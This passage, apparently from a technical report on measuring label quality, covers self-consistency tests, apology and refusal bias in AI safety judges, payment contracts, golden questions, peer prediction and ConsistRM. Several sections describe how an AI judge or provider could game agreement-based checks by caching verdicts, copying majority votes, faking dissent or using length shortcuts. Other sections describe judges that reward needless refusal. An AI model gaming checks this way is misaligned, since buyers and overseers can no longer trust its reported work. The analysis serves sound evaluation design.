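Ji and colleagues' crowdworkers matched the researchers 83.8% of the time, which provides a rough test, although the kind of label and GPT-4's help may limit how well the figure applies to unaided preferences. Taken at face value, it implies a signal strength of at least 0.68, and about 370 expert checks would be enough in an actual test. A test using repeated labels would then need fewer items only if careful annotators agreed with themselves more than 83.8% of the time.

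For self-consistency, Liu and colleagues simulated the annotators. In each of 10,000 trials, they drew $n$ matches or mismatches at random for an annotator with commitment level $\eta_0$, using the agreement rate $(1 + (1-\delta)\eta_0)/2$ from their model. They chose whichever level, $\eta_0$ or $\eta_1$, made the result more likely, and counted the wrong choices. They repeated this for $\eta_1$ with another 10,000 trials, then added the two error rates and compared the total with the minimum for expert checks.

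Repeated AI judgments had a lower error than expert checks over a wide range of $n$, even at the highest values of δ tested, and the gap was largest on PKU-SafeRLHF. In the earlier example, with $\eta_0 = 0.8$ and $\eta_1 = 1$, reaching a combined error of 10% took about 50 repeats if δ was 0.02 and 200 if it was 0.20. With δ at 0.20, 50 repeats would leave a combined error of about 41%. On pairs that split readers 70 to 30, the minimum combined error for expert checks is 42% after 50 checks and 24% after 200.

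The error for repeats in these trials depends only on $n$, δ and the two commitment levels, so it would be the same for any dataset. The comparison on PKU-SafeRLHF favours repeats only because expert checks appear to do so badly there. The trials also generate verdicts from the same model that the test assumes, so they confirm that the test works if the model is right, but not that people or AI judges behave like the model.

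### AI judges and apologetic answers

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested eleven AI models from five families as judges of safety. The models compared 2,303 pairs of answers to 576 prompts written by specialist safety annotators. The prompts cover misinformation, child sexual abuse material, toxicity, sexually explicit content and self-harm. Three people labelled each pair.

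The first test repeated the judgements at temperature 0. Results hardly changed between runs for eight of the judges. For the other three, Llama 3 70B, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, between 3.1% and 5.7% of results changed. By this measure, all eleven judges look dependable.

They then tested whether the judges responded to features unrelated to safety. In one test, a judge compared an answer with a copy that had an apology added at the start, such as a claim that the chatbot could not respond. The rest was unchanged, including any harmful content, so the correct verdict was a tie. In the table, a score of 97 means that the apologetic copy won 97 percentage points more often than the original.

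A second test used pairs of answers from two different models. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added the apology to every answer from one model and measured how much that model's win rate changed. They also measured the effect of changing the answer order, where a positive number means the judge favoured the first position.

| Judge | Preference for the apologetic copy | Win-rate shift from an apology | Win-rate shift from position |
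|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | −4 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | −15 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 76 | 12 | −23 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | −29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 | 18 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48 | 12 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | 4 | −16 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 40 | 5 | −1 |
| Mistral Large | 39 | 1 | −12 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 13 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 0 |

Among the eight judges that barely changed between runs, the preference for apologies ranges from −49 to 76, so repeating the same prompt would not have revealed these differences. An order swap doesn't identify the affected judges either. Across all eleven judges, the Spearman correlation between the size of the position shift and the size of the apology shift is about 0.04, though eleven judges are too few for a precise estimate. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, has one of the smaller position shifts but the largest apology shift.

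The effect is much smaller when the answers really differ, but a shift of 15 points could still reverse the ranking of two similar models. Other surface features mattered less in this second test. A fake citation lowered the win rate by up to 8 points, while a longer rewording or a closing offer of further help moved it by at most 2 points.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also compared each judge's verdicts, with the answers shown in both orders, with the majority of the three human labels. Judges that agreed more with people were not necessarily less sensitive to surface features. This can happen because safe answers often contain apologies. If 80% of the safe answers in a dataset begin with an apology, a judge can match most of the labels by recognising apologies, but it will be less accurate on harmful answers that contain them.

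Combining the verdicts of several judges improved agreement with people and reduced sensitivity to surface features, provided the researchers considered each judge's known biases when choosing the panel. Even the best panel remained sensitive to these features, which is unsurprising because nine of the eleven judges strongly preferred the apologetic copy, and a vote among them would preserve that preference.

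The judges in this test are models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may handle apologies better. A developer can run the tie test on a current judge without paying for expert labels. The two answers have the same content, so a judge that consistently prefers one has made a mistake.

### Judges that reward refusal

A preference for apologies is one form of a broader tendency to reward anything that looks like a refusal. Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol is dangerous for a toddler. Answer A gives the threshold and a poison helpline number, while answer B apologises and declines to discuss drugs. A judge that always favours refusal picks B every time, so it can pass every consistency test, as can a judge that always prefers the longer answer.

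This habit is hard to notice on prompts like PKU-SafeRLHF's. Nearly every prompt there asks for something harmful, so refusing is usually the safer choice and the judge will match most harmlessness labels. The separate helpfulness labels make the habit easier to notice, because an expert who compared the two paracetamol answers on helpfulness would choose A. With only one overall label, the same verdict could reflect either a strict view of safety or a failure to read the question.

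A developer can use two small sets of response pairs to test whether a judge favours refusals or apologetic wording. In the first set, the requests sound dangerous but are harmless, and each pair contains a useful answer and a refusal. In the second, the requests are harmful, and each pair contains a plain refusal and a harmful answer that begins with a long apology. A judge that favours any refusal will fail the first set, and one that favours apologetic wording may fail both.

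### Accuracy on answers from attacked models

Developers often use AI judges to decide whether an attack has made a model produce harmful text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four specialised safety judges with human labels. The answers came from four open models under five kinds of attack, one of which was asking the harmful question directly. On 2,746 answers, half of them harmful according to the human labels, the judges were on average slightly better than chance. One judge was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain harmful requests and 58% of Gemma-27B's.

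On several kinds of request, the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong, so agreement between them did not solve the problem. One judge was right on 59% of answers overall, but on only 30% of those that the other three had all misjudged. If the judges made mistakes independently, the second figure would also be about 59%, so they must share many of their errors.

These figures come from unusually difficult cases, so they do not show that safety judges are close to chance in general. To save effort, the researchers asked people to label only answers that another AI judge had flagged as harmful. This removed most of the obvious refusals, which any reasonable judge would get right. People found that only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers (22%) were harmful, so the sample consists largely of cases that one judge had got wrong. They also counted an answer as harmful if it tried to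 comply, even if its instructions would not work, so a judge with a stricter definition would disagree with them on some answers. But a developer who relies on a judge to catch successful attacks needs it to be right on these difficult cases.

### Disagreement about what counts as harm

Some disagreement over safety labels comes from different values. Ji and colleagues' severity scale for PKU-SafeRLHF lists both an organised but unauthorised medium-sized protest and expressing a wish to overthrow the government as moderate harm. Readers in different countries, or with different politics, could reasonably disagree about an answer that helps someone plan such a protest.

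An annotator who considers the protest legitimate will give the same verdict both times, so a self-consistency check will rightly show no carelessness. An expert who follows the written scale will mark that verdict as wrong. Self-consistency has the advantage of not penalizing unusual views when the company wants to know what people think, but if it wants annotators to apply its rules, it needs someone to compare the labels with those rules.

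An AI judge usually has the rules in its prompt, so the company is normally asking it to apply them. A judge that consistently ignores a rule has failed at that task, even if its verdicts are stable.

### Rare and severe harm

Average agreement is a poor guide to safety because the most important cases are often rare. Suppose a company has 10,000 pairs, of which 200 (2%) involve severe harm, such as instructions for poisoning a city's water supply. Three judges are always right on the 9,800 ordinary pairs but differ on the severe ones. One of them is misled by apologies and always chooses an apologetic answer with working instructions over a plain refusal.

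| Judge's verdicts on severe pairs | Agreement with itself, all pairs | Agreement with experts, all pairs | Agreement with experts, severe pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Chosen at random | 99% | 99% | 50% |
| Always wrong | 100% | 98% | 0% |

The third judge agrees with experts on 98% of all pairs but gets every severe pair wrong. It always agrees with itself, so a company that selected judges by self-consistency would choose it over the judge that guesses.

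Ji and colleagues' comparison of safety filters includes a similar case. OpenAI's Moderation API flagged only 5% of the answers that annotators had marked unsafe, and 0.2% of the safe ones. Its accuracy was 53% on their test set, where unsafe answers are common. If only 2% of answers were unsafe, the same error rates would give an accuracy of

$$0.02 \times 0.05 + 0.98 \times 0.998 = 0.979.$$

The filter would be right 97.9% of the time while missing 95% of the unsafe answers. (Part of the low detection rate reflects a difference in scope, because the dataset covers 19 kinds of harm and the filter was built around fewer.)

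Severe cases can also be harder to recognise. Ji and colleagues trained their own filter to predict severity. It classified 85% of answers correctly, but labelled only 64% of the severe ones as severe. It probably labelled many of the others as moderate, since it classified 94% of all unsafe answers as unsafe. Confusing severe with moderate harm is still a problem for a developer who wants to treat severe cases differently.

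One remedy is to weight mistakes by their consequences. If a mistake on a severe pair counts 100 times as much as one on an ordinary pair, the third judge's 200 mistakes have a weighted total of 20,000. A judge that is right on 95% of both kinds makes 490 ordinary mistakes and 10 severe ones, for a weighted total of 1,490. This judge is far safer to use despite its lower agreement rate. The factor of 100 is a value judgement, but so is counting every mistake equally, which is harder to defend.

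The expert sample also has to contain enough severe pairs. A random sample of 246 pairs would include about five, and the third judge would get five pairs wrong and score 98%. Estimating its accuracy on severe pairs to within 10 percentage points takes up to 96 of them, and a random sample would need about 4,800 pairs to include that many. Sampling severe pairs separately avoids most of this labelling, but the company has to find them without using the judge it is testing. A filter that finds 64% of severe cases will tend to supply the more obvious ones, so experts should also label a random sample of the pairs it did not select.

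## Paying for judgements according to their agreement

A company that buys labels wants its annotators to read carefully, but it sees only the finished labels, so annotators may read carelessly to save time. Economists call this problem moral hazard. The company can't pay for effort it can't see, so it has to pay for something measurable that rises with effort, such as the agreement rate. Liu and colleagues calculate how much a company loses by paying on such a noisy measure. Their results favour self-consistency, but they still assume that careless annotators guess. An annotator who uses a shortcut instead of guessing can earn more than a careful one, and a company that sells AI judgements can score well with even less effort.

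### Two ways to pay

Under a threshold bonus, the annotator gets a base payment, plus a bonus if enough repeated pairs receive matching verdicts. Under linear pay, every match adds the same amount. With 100 repeats, for example, a company could offer a $50 bonus for at least 90 matches, or 50 cents for each match.

In the model, the annotator chooses a commitment level $\eta$, gets satisfaction $G(w)$ from a payment $w$, and bears an effort cost $E(\eta)$. Each extra dollar adds less satisfaction than the one before, so the annotator is risk-averse and would take a certain $100 over a coin toss between $50 and $150. The company values the work at $\mu(\eta)$. If it could observe $\eta$, it would pay a fixed sum for an agreed level of care and earn

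$$\max_{\eta}\ \mu(\eta) - G^{-1}\big(E(\eta)+U_0\big),$$

where $U_0$ is the satisfaction the annotator could get by turning the job down. Economists call this benchmark the first best. With only $n$ checked items to go on, the company falls short of it by an amount that shrinks in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{I\,n\log n}}\ \text{ for the threshold bonus and }\ \frac{1}{I\,n}\ \text{ for linear pay}, \qquad I = \frac{c^2}{1-c^2\eta^2}.$$

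Here $c$ is the signal strength derived earlier, and $I$ is the Fisher information, which measures how much one check reveals about small changes in $\eta$. Liu and colleagues also prove that no contract based on the same checks can shrink the loss at a faster rate than linear pay.

The rate for linear pay follows from the risk it creates. Raising $\eta$ by a small amount raises the agreement rate by $c/2$ times that amount, so the payment per unit of agreement, $b$, has to satisfy roughly

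$$b\cdot\frac{c}{2}\cdot G'(w) = E'(\eta).$$

A weak signal therefore requires steeper pay, and steeper pay depends more on luck. The variance of the payment is

$$\frac{b^2(1-c^2\eta^2)}{4n} = \frac{1}{I\,n}\left(\frac{E'(\eta)}{G'(w)}\right)^2,$$

and a risk-averse annotator wants compensation in proportion to it.

A threshold bonus does worse because it rewards extra care only near the threshold. An annotator far above it is almost certain to get the bonus and can relax. More checks measure the agreement rate more precisely, which lets the annotator work closer to the threshold. The risk of just missing it therefore falls only slowly. If annotators had to choose between a few fixed levels of effort, they could not relax slightly, and the loss would shrink exponentially with $n$.

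### How large the loss is

Liu and colleagues illustrate the theory with $G(w) = 1-e^{-w}$, $E(\eta) = 0.18\eta^2$, $\mu(\eta) = \frac12\eta^{0.8}$, $U_0 = 0$ and $\delta = 0.02$. In the first best, the annotator judges 94% of items with care for a payment of 0.175, and the company keeps 0.303. With linear pay, the company loses about $0.0123/n$, which is 0.04% of the 0.303 with 100 repeats. With a threshold bonus that induces the same level of care, it loses about 0.3%, by direct calculation.

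The variance formula extends this to other signal strengths. The table uses the values of $\delta$ and $\bar c$ from the earlier comparison of repeats with expert checks.

| Method | Signal strength | Loss with linear pay and 100 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats, δ = 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.04% |
| Repeats, δ = 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.2% |
| Expert checks, c̄ = 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.7% |
| Repeats, δ = 0.64 | 0.36 | 1.8% |
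| Expert checks, c̄ = 0.20 | 0.20 | 6.5% |

With the weakest signal, a company would need about 16,000 expert checks to match 100 repeats at $\delta = 0.02$. But with only 100 expert checks, it would still get more than 93% of the first best. The loss excludes the cost of checking, which probably matters more. An expert's time is expensive, while 100 repeats add 10% to the work of someone who labels 1,000 pairs a week. The low cost of repeats may be a better argument for them than their faster convergence.

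Liu and colleagues ran contract simulations for the same four datasets. Under the same type of contract, self-consistency generally brought the company closer to the first best than expert checks did. Its advantage was larger on PKU-SafeRLHF than on HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and Skywork. Linear pay closed the gap to the first best faster than the threshold bonus did. On PKU-SafeRLHF, linear pay and the bonus kept the same ranking for $\delta$ up to 0.20, and two other sets of utility functions gave broadly similar results.

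No annotator worked under any of these contracts. The PKU result is also open to the earlier doubt about whether the pairs are ambiguous or the reward model judged them badly. The simulations searched over payments in steps of 0.05, which are large relative to a first-best payment of 0.175, so small differences between contracts could come from the step size.

The best linear contract has another practical problem. At $\delta = 0.02$ it combines a payment of 0.83 per unit of agreement with a base of −0.62, so an annotator whose agreement rate fell below 75% would owe the company money, which few companies could collect. A further simulation avoids this by setting the base to zero and offering only a bonus for reaching a threshold agreement rate. The company starts without knowing how the annotator will respond, and tries 30 combinations of bonus and threshold over 1,500 rounds. The best combination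 pays 0.15 for an agreement rate of at least 85%, and is worth 0.286 to the company. An algorithm that kept exploring reached 99.6% of that value in the last 200 rounds, while one that tried each contract once and then stuck with the one that looked best reached 88.6%.

The learning algorithm estimates the quality of the labels from the agreement rate. If the annotator always chose the longer answer, every repeated judgement would match, and the algorithm would record perfect commitment. It would then settle on the smallest bonus, 0.05, and calculate a utility of 0.45 for the company. That is well above the 0.286 from an honest annotator, even though the labels might be worthless.

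### What effort and risk mean for an AI supplier

If the annotator cares only about average pay, the loss disappears. The company can offer $\alpha + \beta\bar A$ with

$$\beta = \frac{2E'(\eta^*)}{c},$$

where $\bar A$ is the share of matches and $\eta^*$ the first-best commitment level, and set $\alpha$ so that the job is just worth taking. Liu and colleagues show that this achieves the first best for any number of checks, even one. A weak signal makes the payments swing more, but such an annotator doesn't mind. Self-consistency then loses its contractual advantage over expert checks, as long as payments can fall below zero.

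A bonus won't change how an AI judge judges unless a developer turns it into a training reward, but the firm that runs the judge does respond to money. The firm's effort is the computing it pays for, such as a larger model, longer reasoning or more votes. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that a provider can secretly replace an expensive model with a cheaper one, and cites earlier work that found this hard to detect from the responses alone.

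Risk neutrality is a more plausible assumption for a large provider than for an individual annotator, because a provider with many customers can average out good and bad luck. Saig and colleagues assume risk neutrality but also rule out negative payments. Under that restriction, the buyer can still lose money, and linear pay may no longer be the better contract.

Suppose a provider can label a batch with a good model for $60 or a poor one for $20. The good model agrees with itself on 95% of repeats, and the poor one on 50%, because it is effectively guessing. If pay is proportional to the agreement rate, with no base payment, the buyer must offer at least $89 times the rate to make the good model worth its extra $40. The buyer then pays $84 on average for work that costs the provider $60. Paying $60 only if at least 80 of 100 repeats match is enough, because the good model will almost certainly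 pass and the poor one will almost certainly fail. This threshold works well here because the provider has only two models to choose from and can't lower quality slightly.

### How a shortcut earns more than careful work

Both contracts fail if the low-effort alternative is a consistent shortcut. A careful judge with $\delta = 0.1$ agrees with itself on 95% of repeats. A judge that always picks the longer answer, the rule that passed every consistency test earlier, agrees with itself on 100%. If a company pays $200 times the agreement rate, the careful judge earns $190 and the judge using the shortcut earns $200 for much less work. A bonus for reaching 90% agreement doesn't help, because the judge using the shortcut always gets it and the careful judge very occasionally misses it.

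The standard estimate of commitment for the shortcut is $(2\times1-1)/0.9 = 1.11$, which is impossible. That could serve as a warning, because a careful judge would match on all 100 repeats only 0.6% of the time. But Liu and colleagues' learning algorithm caps the estimate at 1, so the shortcut gets a perfect score. A company could investigate agreement that is too high, but only if it knew $\delta$ well. An annotator who knew about the test could evade it by reversing 5% of the repeated verdicts.

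An AI provider paid for agreement can get near-perfect agreement at no extra cost by storing each verdict and returning it whenever the same pair comes back, or by running the judge at temperature 0. Swapping the order of the answers does little to prevent the reuse of stored verdicts, because a program can easily recognise the same two texts in reverse order.

The next table shows how different scoring rules treat the careful judge and two shortcuts. It assumes that the company shuffles the answers, that position doesn't affect the careful judge, and that the longer answer comes first in half of the cases.

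| Basis for payment | Careful judge | Always the longer answer | Always the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on identical repeats | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Agreement after an order swap | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Agreement on repeats minus agreement on unrelated pairs | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Accuracy on golden questions balanced for length | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An order swap removes the reward for a position habit but leaves the length rule untouched. To subtract agreement on unrelated pairs, the company compares the verdicts on two different pairs and counts how often both favour the answer in the same position. A judge that always says "first" matches every time, so its score falls to zero. The length rule picks the first answer on half the pairs, as the careful judge does, so both lose 0.50 and the length rule still scores higher, at 0.50 to 0.45.

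As with the earlier consistency tests, no adjustment based only on a judge's own verdicts can fix this. The company needs some outside information about which answers are better.

### Golden questions

A golden question is an item with a known answer, mixed in unannounced with the other items. Suppose the company writes 20 of them, and the longer answer is right in exactly 10. The length rule scores 10 out of 20 every time. The careful judge contradicts itself on 5% of repeats. If these contradictions come from independent errors, its verdicts are right about 97.4% of the time.

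Golden questions don't have to determine the whole payment. If they carry a weight $g$ and agreement carries the rest, the careful judge earns more when

$$0.95(1-g) + 0.974g > (1-g) + 0.5g,$$

which holds for any $g$ above about 0.10. That reverses the ranking of the payments, but it doesn't yet make careful work worthwhile. If careful reading costs the annotator an extra $60 of time and the maximum payment is $200, the weight has to be at least two-thirds. At that point most of the incentive comes from known answers, and self-consistency plays a supporting role.

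In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that golden questions need clear answers and should look like ordinary items. To find candidates cheaply, they select the pairs for which a reward model's preference probability is furthest from ½. They suggest that experts can then filter these pairs. On most of the six datasets they examined, the reward model matched over 90% of the human labels for the 10% of pairs it was most certain about.

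Choosing pairs this way could undo the protection against the length rule. If the reward model is most confident when the better answer is also longer, the golden set will contain mostly such pairs. If the longer answer were right in 95% of them, the length rule would be 95% accurate, almost as accurate as the careful judge. After selecting the set, the company therefore has to balance it for length and for any other shortcut it suspects, such as a preference for apologies in safety data.

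Liu, Cai and colleagues also ran an experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. They compared golden questions that looked like normal preference pairs with test items containing an explicit instruction, such as "Please select the first option". For each type, they split the annotators into those who answered every test item correctly and those who made at least one mistake, then compared the two groups' accuracy on the remaining items. The difference in accuracy was larger with the normal-looking golden questions.

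They suggest that these questions influenced behaviour more, but the result mainly shows that the questions were better at distinguishing good annotators from bad ones. Someone who is good at judging preference pairs will tend to do well on both the golden questions and the other pairs, however hard they try. An instruction to click the first option tests only whether a person has read it. An experiment to test whether golden questions increase effort would have to compare annotators who know that their pay depends on them with annotators who don't.

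Annotators can also learn to recognise a small set of golden questions, so Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using a few tens to a hundred. The risk is greater with an AI provider, which can record every item it receives and look for ones that several customers send. Replacing the questions regularly takes expert time, though far less than having experts label the whole dataset.

### Peer prediction

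Peer prediction tries to reward honest answers without any known ones. It scores a report by how well it helps to predict someone else's report, on the theory that people who know something about the same question give related answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply the idea to language models. Several participant models answer a question. Another model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer, $A_t$, before and after seeing another participant's answer, $A_s$. The participant who wrote $A_s$ receives

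$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t).$$

If $A_s$ raises the expert's probability from 0.10 to 0.40, the score is $\log 4 = 1.39$. If it misleads the expert and lowers the probability to 0.05, the score is −0.69. The system repeats this for every pair of participants and every expert. The "expert" can be a small, fairly weak model because it only has to predict text, not decide who is right.

The theory guarantees that each participant does best by answering honestly if everyone else does, and that no other equilibrium pays anyone more on average. This requires all the models to start with the same beliefs about how answers are distributed. Qiu and colleagues show that when beliefs differ, the incentive still approximately holds if the group is large and varied. Their guarantee does not cover participants who coordinate.

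In the training experiment, they first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers with high and low peer-prediction scores, without using the correct answers. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert model had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of a conventional AI judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

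Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores identify honest participants. When the participants were 5 to 20 times larger than a conventional AI judge, the judge's scores were worse than random guesses. Peer prediction still worked when participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert, and it worked better as the size gap grew. They explain that a weak expert can't work out the answer itself, so it relies more on participants' answers, and a misleading answer harms its predictions more.

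Conversely, a stronger expert can make the method useless. A separate test measured the correlation between each method's scores and whether answers were correct. The "consistency" row gives the results for a consistency-based method included for comparison.

| Method | 0.5B expert or judge | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.195 | −0.042 | −0.160 |
| Consistency | 0.080 | 0.079 | 0.151 |
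| AI judge | −0.024 | 0.185 | 0.238 |

All the correlations are low, partly because correctness takes only two values. Peer prediction with the small expert did better than the consistency method at any size, but a 7B judge did better than both. With a 7B expert, wrong answers tended to get higher peer-prediction scores. A company would therefore need some items with known answers to choose the expert, and Qiu and colleagues recommend testing candidate experts on such items.

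The method also fails when too many participants are dishonest. In one test with four participants and a 7B expert, the deceptive ones earned more than the honest ones once they made up half the group. Results were better with a 360-million-parameter expert, but mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive. Performance also varied by subject. Across topics, the correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.66 in science and mathematics and 0.33 in other subjects, including 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The lower correlations outside science and mathematics are discouraging for preference labels, which often concern subjective questions.

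These experiments used long written answers, typically 300 to 1,000 words, so applying their results to a choice between two answers is an extrapolation. The length rule would still be a problem there. Suppose careful judges match each other on 69% of pairs, as Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers did on helpfulness, and an expert who knows this starts from even odds. One careful judge's verdict then scores an average of 0.07 for predicting another's. If all the judges follow the length rule, each verdict predicts the others perfectly and scores $\log 2 = 0.69$, more than nine times as much.

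This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes participants can only report or distort their own honest answer. In practice they can also see the length of each response and coordinate on it without communicating. Where length is unrelated to quality, a single judge who switched to the length rule while the others judged carefully would earn roughly nothing, so the rule pays only if others use it too. Several copies of one AI judge would meet that condition because they would switch together.

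The company can remove this reward by giving the expert the length of both answers and examples of past verdicts. The expert would then predict the length-based verdict, so seeing another one would add nothing to the score. But this works only for shortcuts the company has thought of.

### Inspecting only part of the work

Golden questions and expert checks cost money, so a buyer may want to use them selectively. Saig and colleagues model a buyer who receives a cheap signal about an AI provider's work and can then pay for a better evaluation. Their contract specifies in advance which signals trigger that evaluation and how much the provider earns in each case. For AI judgements, the cheap signal could be the agreement rate, and the better evaluation could be a set of expert labels.

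The value of such a contract depends on the cheap signal. In one of Saig and colleagues' examples, good work costs the provider 1 and is worth 2 to the buyer, while bad work costs nothing and is worth nothing. The cheap signal is the same in both cases, and an inspection that reveals whether the work is good costs 1. To get good work, the buyer has to pay the provider 1 and spend another 1 on the inspection, which uses up the work's entire value.

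Agreement can be just as uninformative. A buyer who knows that careful judges match on about 95% of repeats could inspect only batches with perfect agreement. This would catch a provider who simply judges by length, while rarely requiring the buyer to inspect careful work. But a provider who adds a few random reversals to the length rule has the same agreement rate as a careful judge, so the rate no longer helps the buyer choose which batches to inspect.

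The buyer could instead inspect batches at random and pay only for those that pass an inspection. Suppose careful work costs the provider $60, the shortcut costs $20, and a $50 inspection always tells them apart. With a 1% chance of inspection and a $6,000 payment for passing, the provider receives $60 on average for careful work and nothing for the shortcut. The buyer spends an average of 50 cents per batch on inspections. A smaller chance of inspection and a larger payment would reduce that cost further, so there is always a slightly better contract. Saig and colleagues prove that this kind of game may have no equilibrium, and they regard such cheap inspection as unrealistic.

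One of their solutions requires that the payment after an inspection never exceed the payment without one. In this example, the buyer would pay $60 for every batch that doesn't fail and inspect two-thirds of them. Taking the shortcut would save the provider $40 but risk losing $60 with probability ⅔, an expected loss of exactly $40. The total cost is about $93 per batch, including $33 for inspections. Their other solution assumes that the buyer can't commit to an inspection probability in advance, which is reasonable if the provider can't verify that probability.

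Finding the best contract can also be difficult. Saig and colleagues give efficient algorithms for when the provider has only a few models to choose from, and another for when the buyer wants the most expensive model and the cheap signal and inspection result are independent once the provider has chosen a model. In the independent case, an optimal contract need only pay for one combination of signal and result. Without such structure, even finding an approximately optimal contract is computationally intractable in general. Saig and colleagues also report that selective inspection outperformed non-adaptive contracts in experiments on question-answering and code-generation data.

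### Selling majority votes

Majority voting gives an AI provider another way to cut costs. Suppose a buyer orders 21 independent verdicts on every pair from a judge that is right 70% of the time. As calculated earlier, the majority would be right 97% of the time. The provider could instead run the judge once, report the same verdict 21 times and save about 95% of the computing cost. The buyer would then receive labels that are right only 70% of the time but appear to be unanimous.

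Paying for agreement gives the provider more reason to copy votes, because copied votes earn the maximum payment and honest votes almost never do. Honest votes would be unanimous on fewer than one pair in a thousand here, so a buyer who knew how often the judge usually disagrees with itself would notice the copying. But the provider could hide it by inventing a few dissenting votes. Sampling records don't rule this out if the provider produces them too.

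A provider that reports its votes honestly may still run too many if the buyer pays per vote. When a judge is right 90% of the time on every try, the majority of five votes is already right 99.1% of the time. Sixteen more votes add less than one percentage point of accuracy but roughly quadruple the bill.

The buyer can avoid both problems by paying for the accuracy of the final label. With 20 golden questions and a pass mark of 18, a genuine 21-vote majority passes about 98% of the time, while a single copied verdict passes less than 4% of the time. The provider can then decide how many votes to collect, since it pays for extra votes and risks failing with too few.

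## Turning agreement into preference labels and a reward model

A developer who has collected repeated verdicts still has to turn them into training labels. The formulas that Liu and colleagues derived for human annotators help little here, because they estimate how carefully one annotator works, while training a reward model requires labels that show which answer in each pair is better. Researchers have tried three ways to get these labels from an AI model's agreement with itself: counting repeated verdicts, comparing two different signals from one model, and searching for labels that fit together across a whole dataset. They tested them on real language models, so the results don't depend on simulated annotators.

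### Counting repeated verdicts

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, train a generative reward model, which writes a critique of both answers before it gives a verdict. Each time a pair comes up in training, the model judges it eight times at a temperature of 1.0. A verdict $y_j$ is −1 if it favours the first answer and +1 if it favours the second. The system averages the eight verdicts, adds the average of the pair's earlier pseudo-labels, and takes the sign of the sum:

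$$\hat y^{(n)} = \mathrm{sgn}\left(\frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} y_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\hat y^{(i)}\right).$$

The first label, $\hat y^{(0)}$, comes from the model before training. A verdict receives a reward of 1 if it matches the new pseudo-label and −1 if it contradicts that label. If the two averages cancel out, the label is 0 and the pair receives no reward in that round.

This formula gives heavy weight to the earlier labels. Suppose the untrained model preferred the first answer, and seven of the eight new verdicts favour the second. The new average is +0.75 and the old one is −1, so the label still favours the first answer. Even a unanimous vote for the second answer would only bring the sum to zero. Unless the original vote was a tie, a label can flip only after at least one unanimous vote against it. If the code follows the published formula, the method effectively trains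 on the original model's verdicts, minus some that the trained model rejects.

Liang and colleagues also reward agreement between critiques. A second model converts each critique into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, which the system uses to measure how similar the critiques are. Those most similar to the rest get an extra 0.1, provided their verdict matches the pseudo-label. This small bonus can have a large effect because the training algorithm, GRPO, compares the eight responses with one another and, in its standard form, divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. When all eight verdicts match the pseudo-label, the rewards differ only by the bonus, and the division scales that difference up to the strength of a full reward, so the model learns only to make its critiques more alike on such pairs.

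The training pairs came from HelpSteer3, a dataset with human preference labels. Liang and colleagues used those labels to select the data, although they describe their method as free of human annotation. They removed every pair on which the untrained model matched the human label in all eight runs, which left 12,098 pairs for Qwen3-8B. A developer without labels could not do this, because they could not tell the pairs the model got right in all eight runs from those it got wrong in all eight.

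The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on five benchmarks. On JudgeBench, a verdict counts as correct only if it is right in both orders.

| Training | RewardBench | PPE | RM-Bench | RMB | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 | 63.8 | 75.8 | 78.8 | 54.3 | 70.9 |
| Human labels, same algorithm | 85.4 | 65.4 | 78.2 | 78.2 | 55.4 | 72.5 |
| Majority vote of current verdicts | 85.3 | 65.0 | 77.4 | 74.2 | 56.8 | 71.7 |
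| ConsistRM | 85.6 | 67.7 | 78.3 | 79.1 | 56.9 | 73.5 |

RewardBench has a safety category and RMB includes harmlessness, but the paper gives only the overall score for each benchmark. A developer of a safety judge therefore can't tell from these results whether the method would make the judge better or worse.

Across four base models, ConsistRM beat training on human labels by 1.0 to 1.6 points, or 1.3 on average (the abstract gives 1.5). The differences are small. JudgeBench, for example, has only 350 pairs, so a score of 57% there has a margin of error of about 5 points.

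Without the critique bonus, the pseudo-labels worked about as well as human labels, averaging 72.2 compared with 72.5 on Qwen3-8B and 70.3 compared with 69.8 on the smaller Qwen3-4B. Most of the advantage came from the bonus, which a developer could also add when training on human labels.

The earlier labels seem to contribute most. When Liang and colleagues removed them and kept the critique bonus, the average fell to 70.4, slightly below the untrained model. When they removed the current votes instead, it fell only to 72.3. This is probably because labels from current votes change as the model changes, so each round's mistakes affect the next round's labels, while the older labels stay fixed.

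Liang and colleagues report that the accuracy of the pseudo-labels rose from 80.25% to 91.5% over 320 training steps, which is harder to explain because the labels can hardly change. Dropping pairs could account for the whole rise only if it removed about 60% of the wrong labels and none of the right ones. The code may update labels more freely than the formula suggests.

Training also made the judge less sensitive to the order of the two responses. Qwen3-4B was right in both orders on 69.7% of RewardBench pairs before training, 71.4% after training on human labels and 74.2% after training with ConsistRM.

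### Comparing two signals from one model

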